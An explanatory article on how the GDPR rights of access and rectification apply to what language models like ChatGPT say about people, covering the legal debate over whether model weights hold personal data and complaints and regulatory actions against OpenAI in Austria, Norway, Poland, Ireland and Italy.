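# How the GDPR rights of access and rectification apply to what language models say about people

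## The rights, and how a language model differs from a search index

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the European Union's main law on personal data and has applied since May 2018. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the "data subject". The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the "controller", and it must respond when a data subject asks to see the data or to have errors corrected. National regulators, called "supervisory authorities", enforce these duties and can order a controller to comply.

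The rights of access and rectification are hard to apply to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network trained on text to predict the next piece of text. It answers questions about named people, sometimes falsely, but its developer keeps no record for each person. This makes it hard to see what a company could show someone who asked for their data, or what exactly it would correct. The missing record does not by itself put LLMs outside the GDPR, which covers automated processing of personal data whether or not the data is in a structured "filing system". Only data processed by hand has to be in such a system for the law to apply. Whether a model's internal numbers count as personal data at all is a separate dispute.

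*Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman et al., 2023) explains this difficulty by comparing LLMs with search engines, the technology that gave rise to the "right to be forgotten". The paper was posted in July 2023 and revised in June 2024, so its technical claims describe the systems of those years.

### What a person can demand

Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access, gives anyone the right to ask a controller whether it processes data about them. If it does, the controller must supply a copy and state the purposes, the categories of data, the recipients and, where possible, how long it will keep the data. If it did not get the data from that person, it must also provide any available information about the source.

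Article 16, the right to rectification, requires the controller to correct inaccurate personal data "without undue delay". The controller must also complete incomplete data where the purpose of processing it calls for this, if necessary by attaching a supplementary statement.

Article 17, the right to erasure, applies on six grounds, including that the controller no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn consent to the processing, or that the processing was unlawful. Inaccuracy is not one of the grounds, so someone who wants a false statement removed has to start from Article 16 or argue that the inaccuracy made the processing unlawful. Unlike Article 16, Article 17 also lists exceptions, which cover processing that is necessary for freedom of expression and information, for legal claims, or for any of three other purposes.

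Under Article 12, a controller has one month from receiving a request to tell the person what it has done. It may take two further months if the complexity or number of requests makes that necessary. If it decides not to act, it must give its reasons within the first month and say that the person can complain to a regulator or go to court. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long will it take?* gives the public the same timetable. Requests are free. A controller can refuse one that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it has to prove this.

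The controller must reply to a request within one month. It must correct the data "without undue delay", but the law sets no number of days for this, although many people think the one-month deadline applies to the correction too. While the controller checks a disputed fact, the person can also demand under Article 18 that it restrict use of the data, which the GDPR defines as marking stored data to limit their later processing. This is easy in a database, where the controller can mark a row, but a language model has no rows to mark.

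Unlike these rights, the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) applies even if nobody makes a request, and a regulator can act on a breach without a complaint. The controller must keep personal data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, given the purpose of the processing. Under Article 5(2), it must also be able to demonstrate its compliance. The principle is softer in one respect, because it requires only reasonable steps, while Article 16 entitles a person to correction and does not mention reasonableness. A developer might therefore argue that it has done all it reasonably can to make its model truthful in general, and still owe a correction to a person the model describes wrongly.

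This text may change because the EU's institutions are negotiating amendments to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that member states' governments want to leave the definition of personal data unchanged.

### Google Spain

The right to be forgotten comes from a dispute over search results for a man's name. In March 2010 Mario Costeja González, who lived in Spain, complained to the Spanish data protection agency about the newspaper *La Vanguardia* and about Google. According to the judgment, which EU Monitor reproduces, searching his name on Google returned links to two of the newspaper's pages from January and March 1998 that announced a property auction connected with the recovery of his social security debts. Zhang and colleagues write that he had come across the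 entry by searching for his own name.

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided the case on 13 May 2014, under the directive that preceded the GDPR. It held that the operator of a search engine is a controller in its own right, because its processing is distinct from the publisher's and has different consequences. A person can therefore go to the operator and, if that fails, to the authorities to have the link removed from the list of results, as Lexgo, a legal news site, summarises the remedy. As a rule, the person's rights outweigh both the operator's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information by searching for the person's name. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the person's rights can give way for particular reasons, such as the person's role in public life.

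The judgment required Google to stop showing the newspaper's pages to people who searched for his name, but the newspaper did not have to delete them, and they stayed online. Google could do this because a search engine keeps an index, a list that connects words to the addresses of pages, and an operator can remove one connection without affecting the rest.

### How a model comes to make a statement about someone

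An LLM has no such list. During training, software shows the network a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers called weights so that the network assigns a higher probability to the word, or fragment of a word, that actually comes next. When training ends, the weights stay and the model no longer consults the text. To produce an answer, it computes

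P(next fragment | all the text so far; weights),

picks a fragment from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the picking usually involves some chance, the same question can produce different answers.

Suppose a user asks when a person was born. If the training text gave the date many times, the model will probably assign nearly all the probability to the correct date. If the text gave it once or never, the model still assigns probabilities to possible dates and, unless it has learned to decline, outputs one that looks no different from a correct date.

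Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce information from its training data. Zhang and colleagues report that they could easily reproduce memorisation of personal data, and that it can happen even when nobody has asked about the person. Hallucination is the production of a false statement, which need not appear anywhere in the training data. A memorised statement has a source that the controller could name under Article 15 and text that it could delete or correct, but a hallucinated statement has neither.

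Zhang and colleagues divide a model's output into accurate memorised data and inaccurate hallucinated data. That leaves out a case which must be common, in which a model repeats an error from a web page. Ordinary rectification fits this kind of false statement best, because it has a source. But neither the user nor the person concerned can usually tell from the answer whether a false statement was repeated from a source or hallucinated.

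### Access

Although they also identify differences, Zhang and colleagues argue that search engines and LLMs are alike in the ways that mattered to the court in 2014. Both take their material from the web, people use both to look things up, and both can make scattered information about a person far easier to find. LLM developers' interests, like Google's, differ from those of the original publishers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should count as controllers.

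The paper also sets aside the stored history of a user's own chats, which causes little conceptual trouble because it exists as a file that the company can find, copy and delete. The difficulty lies with what the paper calls in-model data.

With a search engine, a person can type in a name and see what the index holds under it. With an LLM, on their account, a person can either inspect the training data or prompt the model. Companies do not always disclose the training data, which are also hard to attribute to particular individuals, and no series of prompts guarantees a full list of what the weights can produce. They see no stable way to get access to hallucinated data.

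The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks. Article 15 requires the controller to supply a copy of the data and an explanation. Typing one's name into Google is a convenient way to discover a problem, but it does not meet that requirement. A developer can also search its own training data for a name, even if the data are secret from the public. It would then have to separate people who share the name, and it would learn what went into the model, which is not the same as what the model outputs. Still, the results would partly answer an access request and give the person more information than they could find alone.

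The point about hallucination is harder to answer. If a false statement arises only when the model generates it, a company that receives a request and runs the same question may get a different falsehood or a correct answer, and the complainant's screenshot may be the only copy of the original statement. On 1 April 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4, the same prompt about a late professor of medicinal chemistry in two separate conversations. The two accounts differed, and both contained errors, including errors about the authorship of work and the date of death.

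One case shows that this can happen, but not how often it happened with GPT-4, let alone with the models of late 2026. The professor was dead and so would have had no rights under the GDPR, which means the example illustrates the mechanism but not a breach.

### Erasure and rectification

There are two ways to remove a page from a search engine's results. The page's owner can take it down, and the entry disappears once the engine's stored copy expires. Or the search engine's operator can delist the link, as in Google Spain, and leave the page online. Similarly, if someone corrects the page, the engine picks up the new version.

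Neither route works for a trained model. Deleting or correcting a document in the training data does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. The change affects only later models, and training one can take months. Zhang and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA, which trained from December 2022 to February 2023, and conclude that this far exceeds the "undue delay" the GDPR allows. They put that limit at about a month, though they concede elsewhere that the law does not strictly specify the figure. A court could accept a slower correction when nothing faster exists, but it would be harder to accept an indefinite wait for a new model that might repeat the error.

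The developer also can't simply delete one person from the weights. Each weight reflects the whole collection of training text, so no group of weights corresponds to a document the way an index entry corresponds to a page. When the model hallucinates a statement, even retraining offers no obvious fix, because there is no source document to remove. Adding correct information about the person might help, but the developer would then be collecting more personal data.

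The authors still see possible remedies, from machine unlearning to filters on a model's output, but think all of them need further research. The remedy in Google Spain is a useful comparison because it was modest. It blocked one route to the information without changing the information itself.

### Chatbots that search the web

Companies were already combining language models with search engines when Zhang and colleagues revised their paper. They noted that Microsoft had built GPT-4 into its Bing search engine and that Google's Gemini could draw on live search. Chatbots now routinely search the web. The software fetches web pages and adds their text to the prompt from which the model writes its answer.

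An answer produced in this way differs less from a search result. It has identifiable sources, a corrected page can change it without any retraining, and the provider can leave a page out of its results much as Google can. But the model still composes the sentences, so an answer can be false even when the page it is based on is accurate. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which generative search engines gave wrong citations or drew wrong conclusions from the material they had retrieved.

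The European Commission has classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, a separate law from the GDPR (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 31 August 2026). The label applies to search services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission reasons that ChatGPT is a hybrid service that meets the definition because it responds to prompts and queries "including by searching the web".

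ChatGPT's DSA designation does not appear to separate the search function from the ordinary chat interface, so it seems to cover more than the reasoning behind it supports. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report 159.1 million users of the search function in the EU and point out that these are only some of ChatGPT's users there. The ordinary chat interface does not always search, and when it does not, the answer comes from the model's weights and the 2023 comparison applies much as before. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the classification defensible but expects its consequences to depend on how it is implemented, because ChatGPT works differently from a classic search engine.

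The designation changes little for someone about whom ChatGPT has said something false. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as those to elections, public security, minors and fundamental rights, under the supervision of the European Commission working with Ireland's media regulator. None of the duties the Commission lists requires OpenAI to show a person their data or correct their birth date. The person must still ask OpenAI for that under the GDPR, and can then go to a data protection authority or a court.

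## Legal analysis: are a model and its answers personal data?

A company must provide access and rectification only for personal data. A chatbot might process such data in the model's weights and in its answers. Regulators disagree about whether the weights contain personal data. They accept that the GDPR can cover answers about people, but lawyers dispute whether it covers every invented statement and what "inaccurate" means for software that generates text.

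### Do the weights hold personal data?

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, the supervisory authority for one German state, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) that language models do not contain personal data. The argument starts from how a model takes in text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, and gives each a number. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the model's weights to reflect which tokens tend to follow which, so after "Mü" the model may favour "ller" over "he", which would make *Mühe*, German for "effort". No part of the model contains the whole name. The Commissioner adds that this is not a kind of encryption, because a key restores an encrypted text completely and no key restores the training data.

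Personal data must "relate" to a person. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, and each of these refers to a particular person or something about them. A token such as "ller" does not, and according to the Commissioner, neither do the learned relationships between tokens. If the weights relate to nobody, it does not matter what means someone might have for identifying a person from them.

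Researchers have nevertheless made models reproduce training text, including personal details. The Commissioner answers that a match can be a coincidence, and checking it requires the training data, which developers rarely publish in full. Under *Breyer*, the court's 2016 judgment on IP addresses, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks take expertise and time, and may break German criminal law. One research team put the cost of its attack at $200, but the Commissioner objects that this covered only the queries, not the skilled work or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

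The argument about tokens would also mean that a name in a word processor file is not personal data, since the file stores the name as numbers, one for each letter, and none of those numbers alone relates to anyone. The relevant test is whether the numbers together can yield the information, so the Hamburg position depends on its claim about extraction. That claim is weak for well-known people, because a chatbot will give their dates of birth in reply to an ordinary question, but it is stronger for someone whose name appeared once on an obscure page.

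The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), on which the national authorities sit, took up the question at the Irish authority's request. Its Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024, rejects a general answer and requires authorities to judge each model separately. Even if nobody designed a model to produce information about people, training data can remain "absorbed" in its parameters (EDPB, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons). The EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

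This test concerns what people can extract from a model, and the developer has to supply the proof. France's supervisory authority, the CNIL, says in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) that developers should document their analysis and, in most cases, attack their own model to see what they can extract. It gives the example of a language model trained on unaltered text from the internet, which it says needs to be tested this way.

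Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, reply directly to the Hamburg Commissioner. They argue that how a model encodes data is irrelevant, since a JPEG file can hold personal data even though nobody can read it by eye. The Danish authority had compared models to statistical reports, but they argue that nobody can query a report with a person's name. They add that a blurred photograph can still identify someone, so imperfect reproduction does not take a model outside the law. They also experimented on GPT-J 6B, a small open model that gave "Trump" as the last name of the US president. They edited its weights so that it answered "Macron", which did not change its answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower. But the model answered "Trump" again when they asked about the president in different words.

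The experiment is good evidence that weights can hold an association specific to one person, but poor evidence about private individuals, because few people appear in training data as often as a president. Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training data word for word, and are more likely to memorise repeated text. They conclude that a model from which someone can extract personal data is itself personal data. This is broader than the rights of access and rectification require, because an access request concerns only the person who makes it, and a model can contain data about a president without containing any about the president's neighbour.

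Other regulators have mostly disagreed with the Hamburg Commissioner. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data. The law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024). It argues that the answer depends on who writes the prompts and who sees the output, so the same weights could contain personal data for one company but not for another. The Board's opinion is not a court judgment, and the Court of Justice had not ruled on the question when the Hamburg Commissioner wrote.

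This dispute matters less than its intensity suggests, because the Hamburg Commissioner still accepts requests about a chatbot's inputs and outputs and requires developers to respect people's rights during training.

| What the person asks for | If the weights hold no personal data | If they do |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of stored prompts and answers about them | Yes | Yes |
| A copy of the training text about them | Yes, if the developer still has it and can find it | The same |
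| An account of what the model memorised about them | No | Yes, as far as the developer can find out |
| Correction of what the chatbot tells users | Yes, by changes outside the model | Yes |
| Retraining or editing of the model | No | Possibly, depending on the cost and the harm |

Even if the Board's view prevailed, it would not settle how the law treats hallucinations. The Board's test concerns data about the people in the training set, and an invented conviction was never in that set. Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal has a stronger argument that the answer is personal data than that the weights are.

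### Is a false answer personal data?

The GDPR's definition of personal data does not require the information to be true, and the right to correct inaccurate data would make no sense if it did. In 2007 the Article 29 Working Party, the group of regulators that preceded the EDPB, wrote that information can be personal data even if it is false or unproven. The Court of Justice also read the definition broadly in *Nowak* (2017), holding that it can cover opinions and assessments as well as objective facts if they are linked to a person by their content, purpose or effect.

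*When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Meyerdierks and Jansen, October 2026) proposed a narrower rule, under which a hallucinated statement's status as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The paper starts from a complaint by the privacy group noyb about ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children. The answer identified the man by giving his full name and some details that resembled his real life.

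Their distinction handles simple cases well. A user who asks for a comic story in which a named neighbour robs a bank learns nothing about the neighbour, but a user who asks who the neighbour is and reads that she robbed a bank forms a false belief about her. However, the legal definition of personal data does not mention how information appears to a reader, and the comic story's content still links it to the neighbour. A paragraph copied from the story can also lose the context that marked it as fiction.

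It would be simpler to consider an answer's appearance when judging its accuracy. The story would then be personal data, which the neighbour could ask to see, but it would not be inaccurate, because it is not presented as fact. Either way, the rule offers developers little protection against complaints like the Norwegian one, in which the answer looked like a statement of fact.

### Is it inaccurate?

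*Nowak* also provides developers' best argument on accuracy. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for his script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It added that accuracy depends on the purpose for which the controller collected the data. An exam script is meant to show what the candidate knew on the day, and wrong answers do that, so a candidate cannot use the right to rectification to improve them afterwards.

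A developer could similarly argue that a language model's purpose is to produce plausible text, so a false but plausible sentence is not inaccurate for that purpose. The UK's regulator, the ICO, accepts part of this reasoning under the UK's version of the GDPR. In its *Generative AI third call for evidence*, it states that a model with a purely creative purpose is unlikely to need accurate outputs as a first priority. It also states that the more users rely on a model for information, the more central accuracy should be to its design and testing.

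The comparison with the exam fails for most questions about people. Nowak's errors were true evidence about him, but an invented conviction is not evidence about the person it names. It is closer to another situation the court mentioned, in which examiners mix up two scripts and attribute one candidate's answers to another, which the court thought would make the data inaccurate. *Nowak* does help a company that logs its chatbot's mistakes to study them, because the log accurately records what the chatbot produced. But this does not mean the company may give the same mistake to the next person who asks.

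### The ChatGPT task force

The EDPB set up a task force in 2023 to coordinate national investigations of ChatGPT, and it published a report on 23 May 2024. Many authorities were investigating at once because OpenAI had no EU establishment until 15 February 2024, so no single authority led the case, according to *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a summary by the law firm William Fry. The report covers the period before 15 February and gives only "preliminary views". According to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, the investigations were still open and the findings were a "common denominator" among the authorities. The report therefore shows what the regulators could agree on at that time, and does not find that OpenAI broke the law.

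The task force acknowledged that the purpose of the processing was to train ChatGPT and not necessarily to provide factually accurate information. But it said users are likely to take the outputs, including those about individuals, "as factually accurate" (quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*), and insisted that the accuracy principle applies in any case.

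The reply is persuasive, though the task force did not fully reconcile it with the concession. Its report divides ChatGPT's processing into five stages and puts training and output in separate ones. The purpose of training may differ from the purpose of answering a question about someone. The idea that ChatGPT has no factual purpose has also become less plausible now that the European Commission has classed it as a search engine under a different law.

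The task force wanted OpenAI to tell users that the generated text may be "biased or made up". It considered such warnings useful for preventing misunderstanding but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", and did not specify what would be sufficient. The task force also concluded that companies cannot excuse non-compliance by claiming that compliance is technically impossible, since the GDPR requires controllers to plan for data protection when they choose how to process data.

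The task force wrote that people must be able to exercise their rights "in an easily accessible manner". It observed that OpenAI suggests people request erasure when ChatGPT's technical complexity makes rectification unfeasible. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* takes this to mean that people cannot get wrong information corrected but can stop ChatGPT from generating it again.

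The task force did not decide whether substituting erasure for rectification is lawful, and the substitution can leave a person worse off. A politician whose birth date ChatGPT gets wrong probably wants it corrected, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss them would not help. Erasure is also harder to claim, because inaccuracy is not one of its grounds. Offering erasure as an additional choice harms nobody, but a company that offers only erasure has replaced the right the person invoked with a different one.

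### When a company can refuse

Article 11 of the GDPR limits these duties where a controller has no need to know who people are. The controller does not have to keep or gather extra information just to identify them. If it can show that it cannot identify the person making a request, the rights in Articles 15 to 20 do not apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. Article 11 does not list the right to object, which is in Article 21, among these rights.

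In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), the CNIL applies this rule to AI. A developer does not normally need to identify the people in its training data, and may ask a requester for the addresses of web pages that mention them or for a username they have used online. The CNIL also accepts that developers generally cannot find everything a model has memorised about a person without that person's help. They can ask the person for prompts that seem to reveal personal data, look for the person in the training data if they still have it, and test whether the model reproduces what they found.

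A proper reply to an access request would state the results of these tests and include examples of outputs containing the person's data. If the developer can neither confirm nor exclude memorisation, it should tell the person that memorisation is possible. If it still has the training data, it should confirm that it used the person's data in training. The reply need not include a full copy of what the model has learned, but merely stating that the model has no database would not be enough.

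Article 11 therefore helps a developer most when someone asks for everything a model contains about them. It helps much less when the person sends a screenshot of an answer containing their full name, along with the prompt that produced it. The company may still have to work out whether the answer came from memorised text, a hallucination or a web page, but it can hardly claim not to know whom the answer concerns.

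Cost also limits what a person can obtain. The CNIL regards retraining as the most effective remedy, but lets developers weigh its expense against the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person. In one of its examples, a developer can in principle refuse a public figure's request to be erased from a large language model. In another, a model built for insurers reveals the financial settlement of a man's claim, and the developer must in principle propose a solution. Neither example covers a private person whom a general chatbot falsely accuses of a crime, though the CNIL does list false accusations and false reports of a death among the harms that count in the person's favour.

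If retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL recommends output filters, provided the developer shows that they work and that users cannot get around them. It prefers general rules against producing personal data to a blacklist of people who have complained, partly because a blacklist can reveal who is on it. A developer can also use a filter until the next scheduled retraining. The CNIL warns that if unlearning techniques improve, companies could have to grant requests they can now refuse.

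The CNIL's *AI and GDPR* states that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing a request. This is difficult to reconcile with the task force's rejection of technical impossibility as an excuse. One way to do so is to say that the law itself contains limits, such as Article 11, and that a company relying on one of them is complying with the law. That argument works for erasure and objection, where the GDPR provides for a balance of interests, but less well for rectification, because Article 16 mentions neither cost nor proportionality. A court might read proportionality into Article 16, but the CNIL's guidance is not a secure basis for doing so.

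Freedom of expression can also justify a refusal. Article 17 makes an exception to erasure for it, and Article 85 requires national laws to reconcile data protection with free expression and allows exemptions for journalism, academic work, art and literature. This defence is much stronger for true information than for false information. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), the Court of Justice held that a search engine must remove a link if the person shows that a more than minor part of the linked content is manifestly inaccurate. The person has to produce reasonable evidence but does not need a prior court ruling. That case concerned erasure and search results. If courts extended it to chatbots, a developer could not easily defend a provably false accusation as information the public has a right to receive.

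### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they must still negotiate with the European Parliament before it can become law. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), citing the news site netzpolitik.org, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. The governments want to keep the current definition of personal data, so their text would leave the dispute over whether a model's weights are personal data largely unchanged.

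The proposed Article 88 bis would expressly let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without consent. KIberblick notes that developers often rely on this basis already, though lawyers have disputed it. If the article became law, people would find it harder to demand erasure by arguing that the training was unlawful. Someone who wanted a false statement corrected would then depend more on Article 16.

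## Case records: complaints, the Italian orders and the Rome judgment

A ruling on a complaint could settle some of these disputes, but the best-documented complaints about ChatGPT have mostly produced correspondence from OpenAI explaining what it can and cannot do for a particular person. Regulators have also spent much of the time since 2023 working out which of them should decide, and a court in Rome annulled Italy's €15 million fine solely on that question.

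### A wrong date of birth

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, founded the group noyb, which brings data protection complaints on people's behalf. When asked for his birthday, ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date. On 4 December 2023, Schrems asked OpenAI for access to his data and for erasure of the false date. OpenAI's reply covered only the data in his user account. The company said it could not block the date without also blocking other information about him.

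noyb complained to the Austrian supervisory authority, the DSB, on 29 April 2024. It did not name Schrems, but he confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. noyb asked the DSB to investigate how OpenAI keeps personal data accurate, to make it comply with the access request and to fine it.

The complaint relies on Article 15 and the accuracy principle but not on Article 16, the right to rectification. noyb's statement announcing the case, *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), does mention that right. Because the complaint omits Article 16, a regulator could assess OpenAI's precautions in general without deciding whether Schrems was entitled to a corrected birth date.

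According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, the DSB tried to broker a settlement in May 2024 and said it would send the complaint to Ireland if that failed. In June, OpenAI sent Schrems another reply to his access request, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. The DSB decided in September that the case was not solely Austrian, and in January 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) passed it to a complaint-handling unit. About 19 months after the filing, the log still listed the case as pending, with no ruling.

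### Why the cases go to Ireland

Normally each supervisory authority enforces the GDPR in its own country. Under the one-stop-shop in Article 56, if a company has an establishment in the EU and its processing affects people in several countries, the authority in the country of its main or only establishment takes the lead. The company deals only with that authority, which must cooperate with the others before it decides.

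OpenAI had no EU establishment when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, so every national authority could act against it. OpenAI says it set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the DPC recognised the subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024. Other authorities can still act if a case concerns only their own country, if they need urgent temporary measures, or if the DPC, as lead authority, declines the case. OpenAI's way of handling errors affects people across Europe, so a case about one Austrian's false birth date may not be purely Austrian.

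### An invented murder conviction

noyb's Norwegian complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who is not a public figure and who had asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed for him on 20 March 2025, the answer described a father who had murdered two sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime.

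The story also correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number and sex of his children, and its age gap between the boys was close to the real one. These details make the story more believable, but they do not show that the model had memorised anything about his family, because Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and a model could have produced the rest by chance.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a template answer. noyb then complained to the Norwegian authority, which applies the GDPR although Norway is outside the EU. The complaint alleged only a breach of the accuracy principle. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and "fine-tune" the model (train it further on selected examples). It also asked for a restriction on the processing of Holmen's data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

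ChatGPT had begun to search the web by the time noyb filed the complaint, and noyb accepted that this made a repeat less likely. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that noyb also argued the falsehood may remain in the training data. That argument is weak if the story was a hallucination. noyb's point that the original conversation still exists is stronger, because OpenAI can delete that conversation.

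noyb tried to keep the case in Norway. It filed only against OpenAI's American company and argued that the Irish subsidiary has no real say over the model. It had found 22 employees there on LinkedIn, most of them in sales and customer support. Even if the subsidiary did share in the decisions, noyb argued, the two companies would be joint controllers and Holmen could choose which one to pursue. The argument did not keep the case in Norway. By 30 June 2025 the DPC was the lead authority, according to noyb, whose log still listed the complaint as pending about ten months after the filing.

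### An access request that the DPC closed

In June 2023 a person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data that it had used to train any model. They also asked for its legal ground for using the data and the names of the third parties that had supplied or received it. Dissatisfied with the answer, they complained to the Dutch authority in October 2023, which sent the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in April 2024. The Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes what followed.

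After the DPC wrote to OpenAI in September 2024, the company gave the person a copy of the data it held and told them the categories of data, the recipients and its retention policy. It said that its training data are unstructured and that it has no index like a search engine's for finding material about an individual. It could search for a specific identifier, but found no instance of the person's verified email address. It promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training and not to train on content from their account.

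The search would have missed any web page that named the person without giving their email address, and OpenAI acknowledged that such a search could not find everything. OpenAI could have asked for the URLs of pages about the person, as the CNIL suggests. If "verified personal data" means mainly an email address, the promised filter could also let pages that only name the person into the next training set.

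The DPC considered that OpenAI had now provided the requested data. In October 2024 the person had written that they were still dissatisfied, partly because the system did not make their data easily accessible. OpenAI then sent its explanation of the email search, and the DPC asked the person to say by a set date if they were still unhappy. They did not reply, so under Irish law the complaint counted as withdrawn. They may have been satisfied or simply given up after nearly two years. The DPC did not rule that a search for an email address satisfies Article 15.

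### A request for correction in Poland

Łukasz Olejnik, a privacy and security researcher, asked OpenAI on 27 March 2023 to correct a ChatGPT biography that gave the wrong title and date for one of his papers. His lawyer, Gawronski (2023), states in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* that OpenAI first replied that it had dealt with the request by blocking answers to questions containing his name. In April it wrote that it could not change the statement but could stop ChatGPT from generating his name, which would also have hidden his real publications.

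Olejnik complained to the Polish authority on 29 August 2023. He relies on Articles 15 (access) and 16 (rectification), so a decision on the merits would have to deal with rectification directly. He also argues that the one-stop-shop does not apply, citing the CNIL's 2019 decision to fine Google after finding that the company's Irish office had no decision-making power over the processing. It is unclear whether the Polish authority has decided the case or passed it to Ireland.

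### The Italian orders

Italy's supervisory authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, went further than any of these complaints. It acted on its own initiative after a software bug on 20 March 2023 showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other users' conversations. Its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which imposed the fine, recounts the whole exchange with OpenAI.

On 30 March 2023 the Garante issued an emergency order that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. One of its reasons was that ChatGPT's statements did not always match the facts. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order on nine conditions. The third required OpenAI to give people in Italy, including those who did not use ChatGPT, an online tool to have inaccurate personal data in its output corrected. If correction was impossible with current technology,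 OpenAI had to erase the data.

This condition allowed erasure only as a fallback to correction. But it was part of an emergency procedure, and the Garante had not found that OpenAI had breached Article 16.

OpenAI replied on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions. On rectification, though, it said only that it was still researching the matter and that people could send an email or use its form for objections and erasure. These channels let people request a correction, but the Garante had asked for a way to obtain one. The Garante did not penalise OpenAI for this, but later fined it for failing to meet the ninth condition, which required an information campaign.

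In November 2023 OpenAI said that it corrected inaccuracies where possible, for example by fine-tuning, and otherwise kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. The Garante's published account mentions screenshots of models declining to give private information, but no example of a corrected fact. OpenAI also told the Garante that over 99 percent of its pre-training data came from public sources, such as the web archive Common Crawl, which is more specific than what it appears to have told the Dutch complainant.

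At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI argued that its model is not a database, and that personal data stop being personal data once software has split the text into tokens for training. The Garante recorded this argument without ruling on it. In July 2024, the Hamburg Commissioner published a similar argument.

### What the fine covered

In January 2024, the Garante formally charged OpenAI with breaching the accuracy principle. OpenAI replied that it warned users about errors, that no language model could be completely accurate, and that a November 2023 study had found lower hallucination rates in its models than in its main competitors'.

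The Garante adopted the ChatGPT task force's view that warnings do not release a company from the accuracy principle. Because it considered the legal question far from resolved and OpenAI was still changing its safeguards, it concluded that the alleged breach was a continuing one, still under way when OpenAI gained its Irish establishment in February 2024. It therefore had no power to decide the charge and sent the file to the DPC.

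It kept the breaches that it considered complete before that date, and fined OpenAI for those:

| Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No proven legal basis for training before launch, poor privacy information, no age checks | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the March 2023 data breach | €320,000 |
| Failure to carry out the information campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 |
| Inaccurate statements about people | No decision, sent to the DPC |

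None of the €15 million fine was for hallucinations. The Garante also ordered a six-month publicity campaign about people's rights. When the Garante announced the decision in December 2024, OpenAI called it "unreasonable" and said it would appeal, according to The Star's *Italian regulator fines OpenAI 15 mln euros for personal data abuses* (2024).

### The Rome judgment

The Tribunale di Roma suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount, and annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante lacked jurisdiction, and did not examine the other nine.

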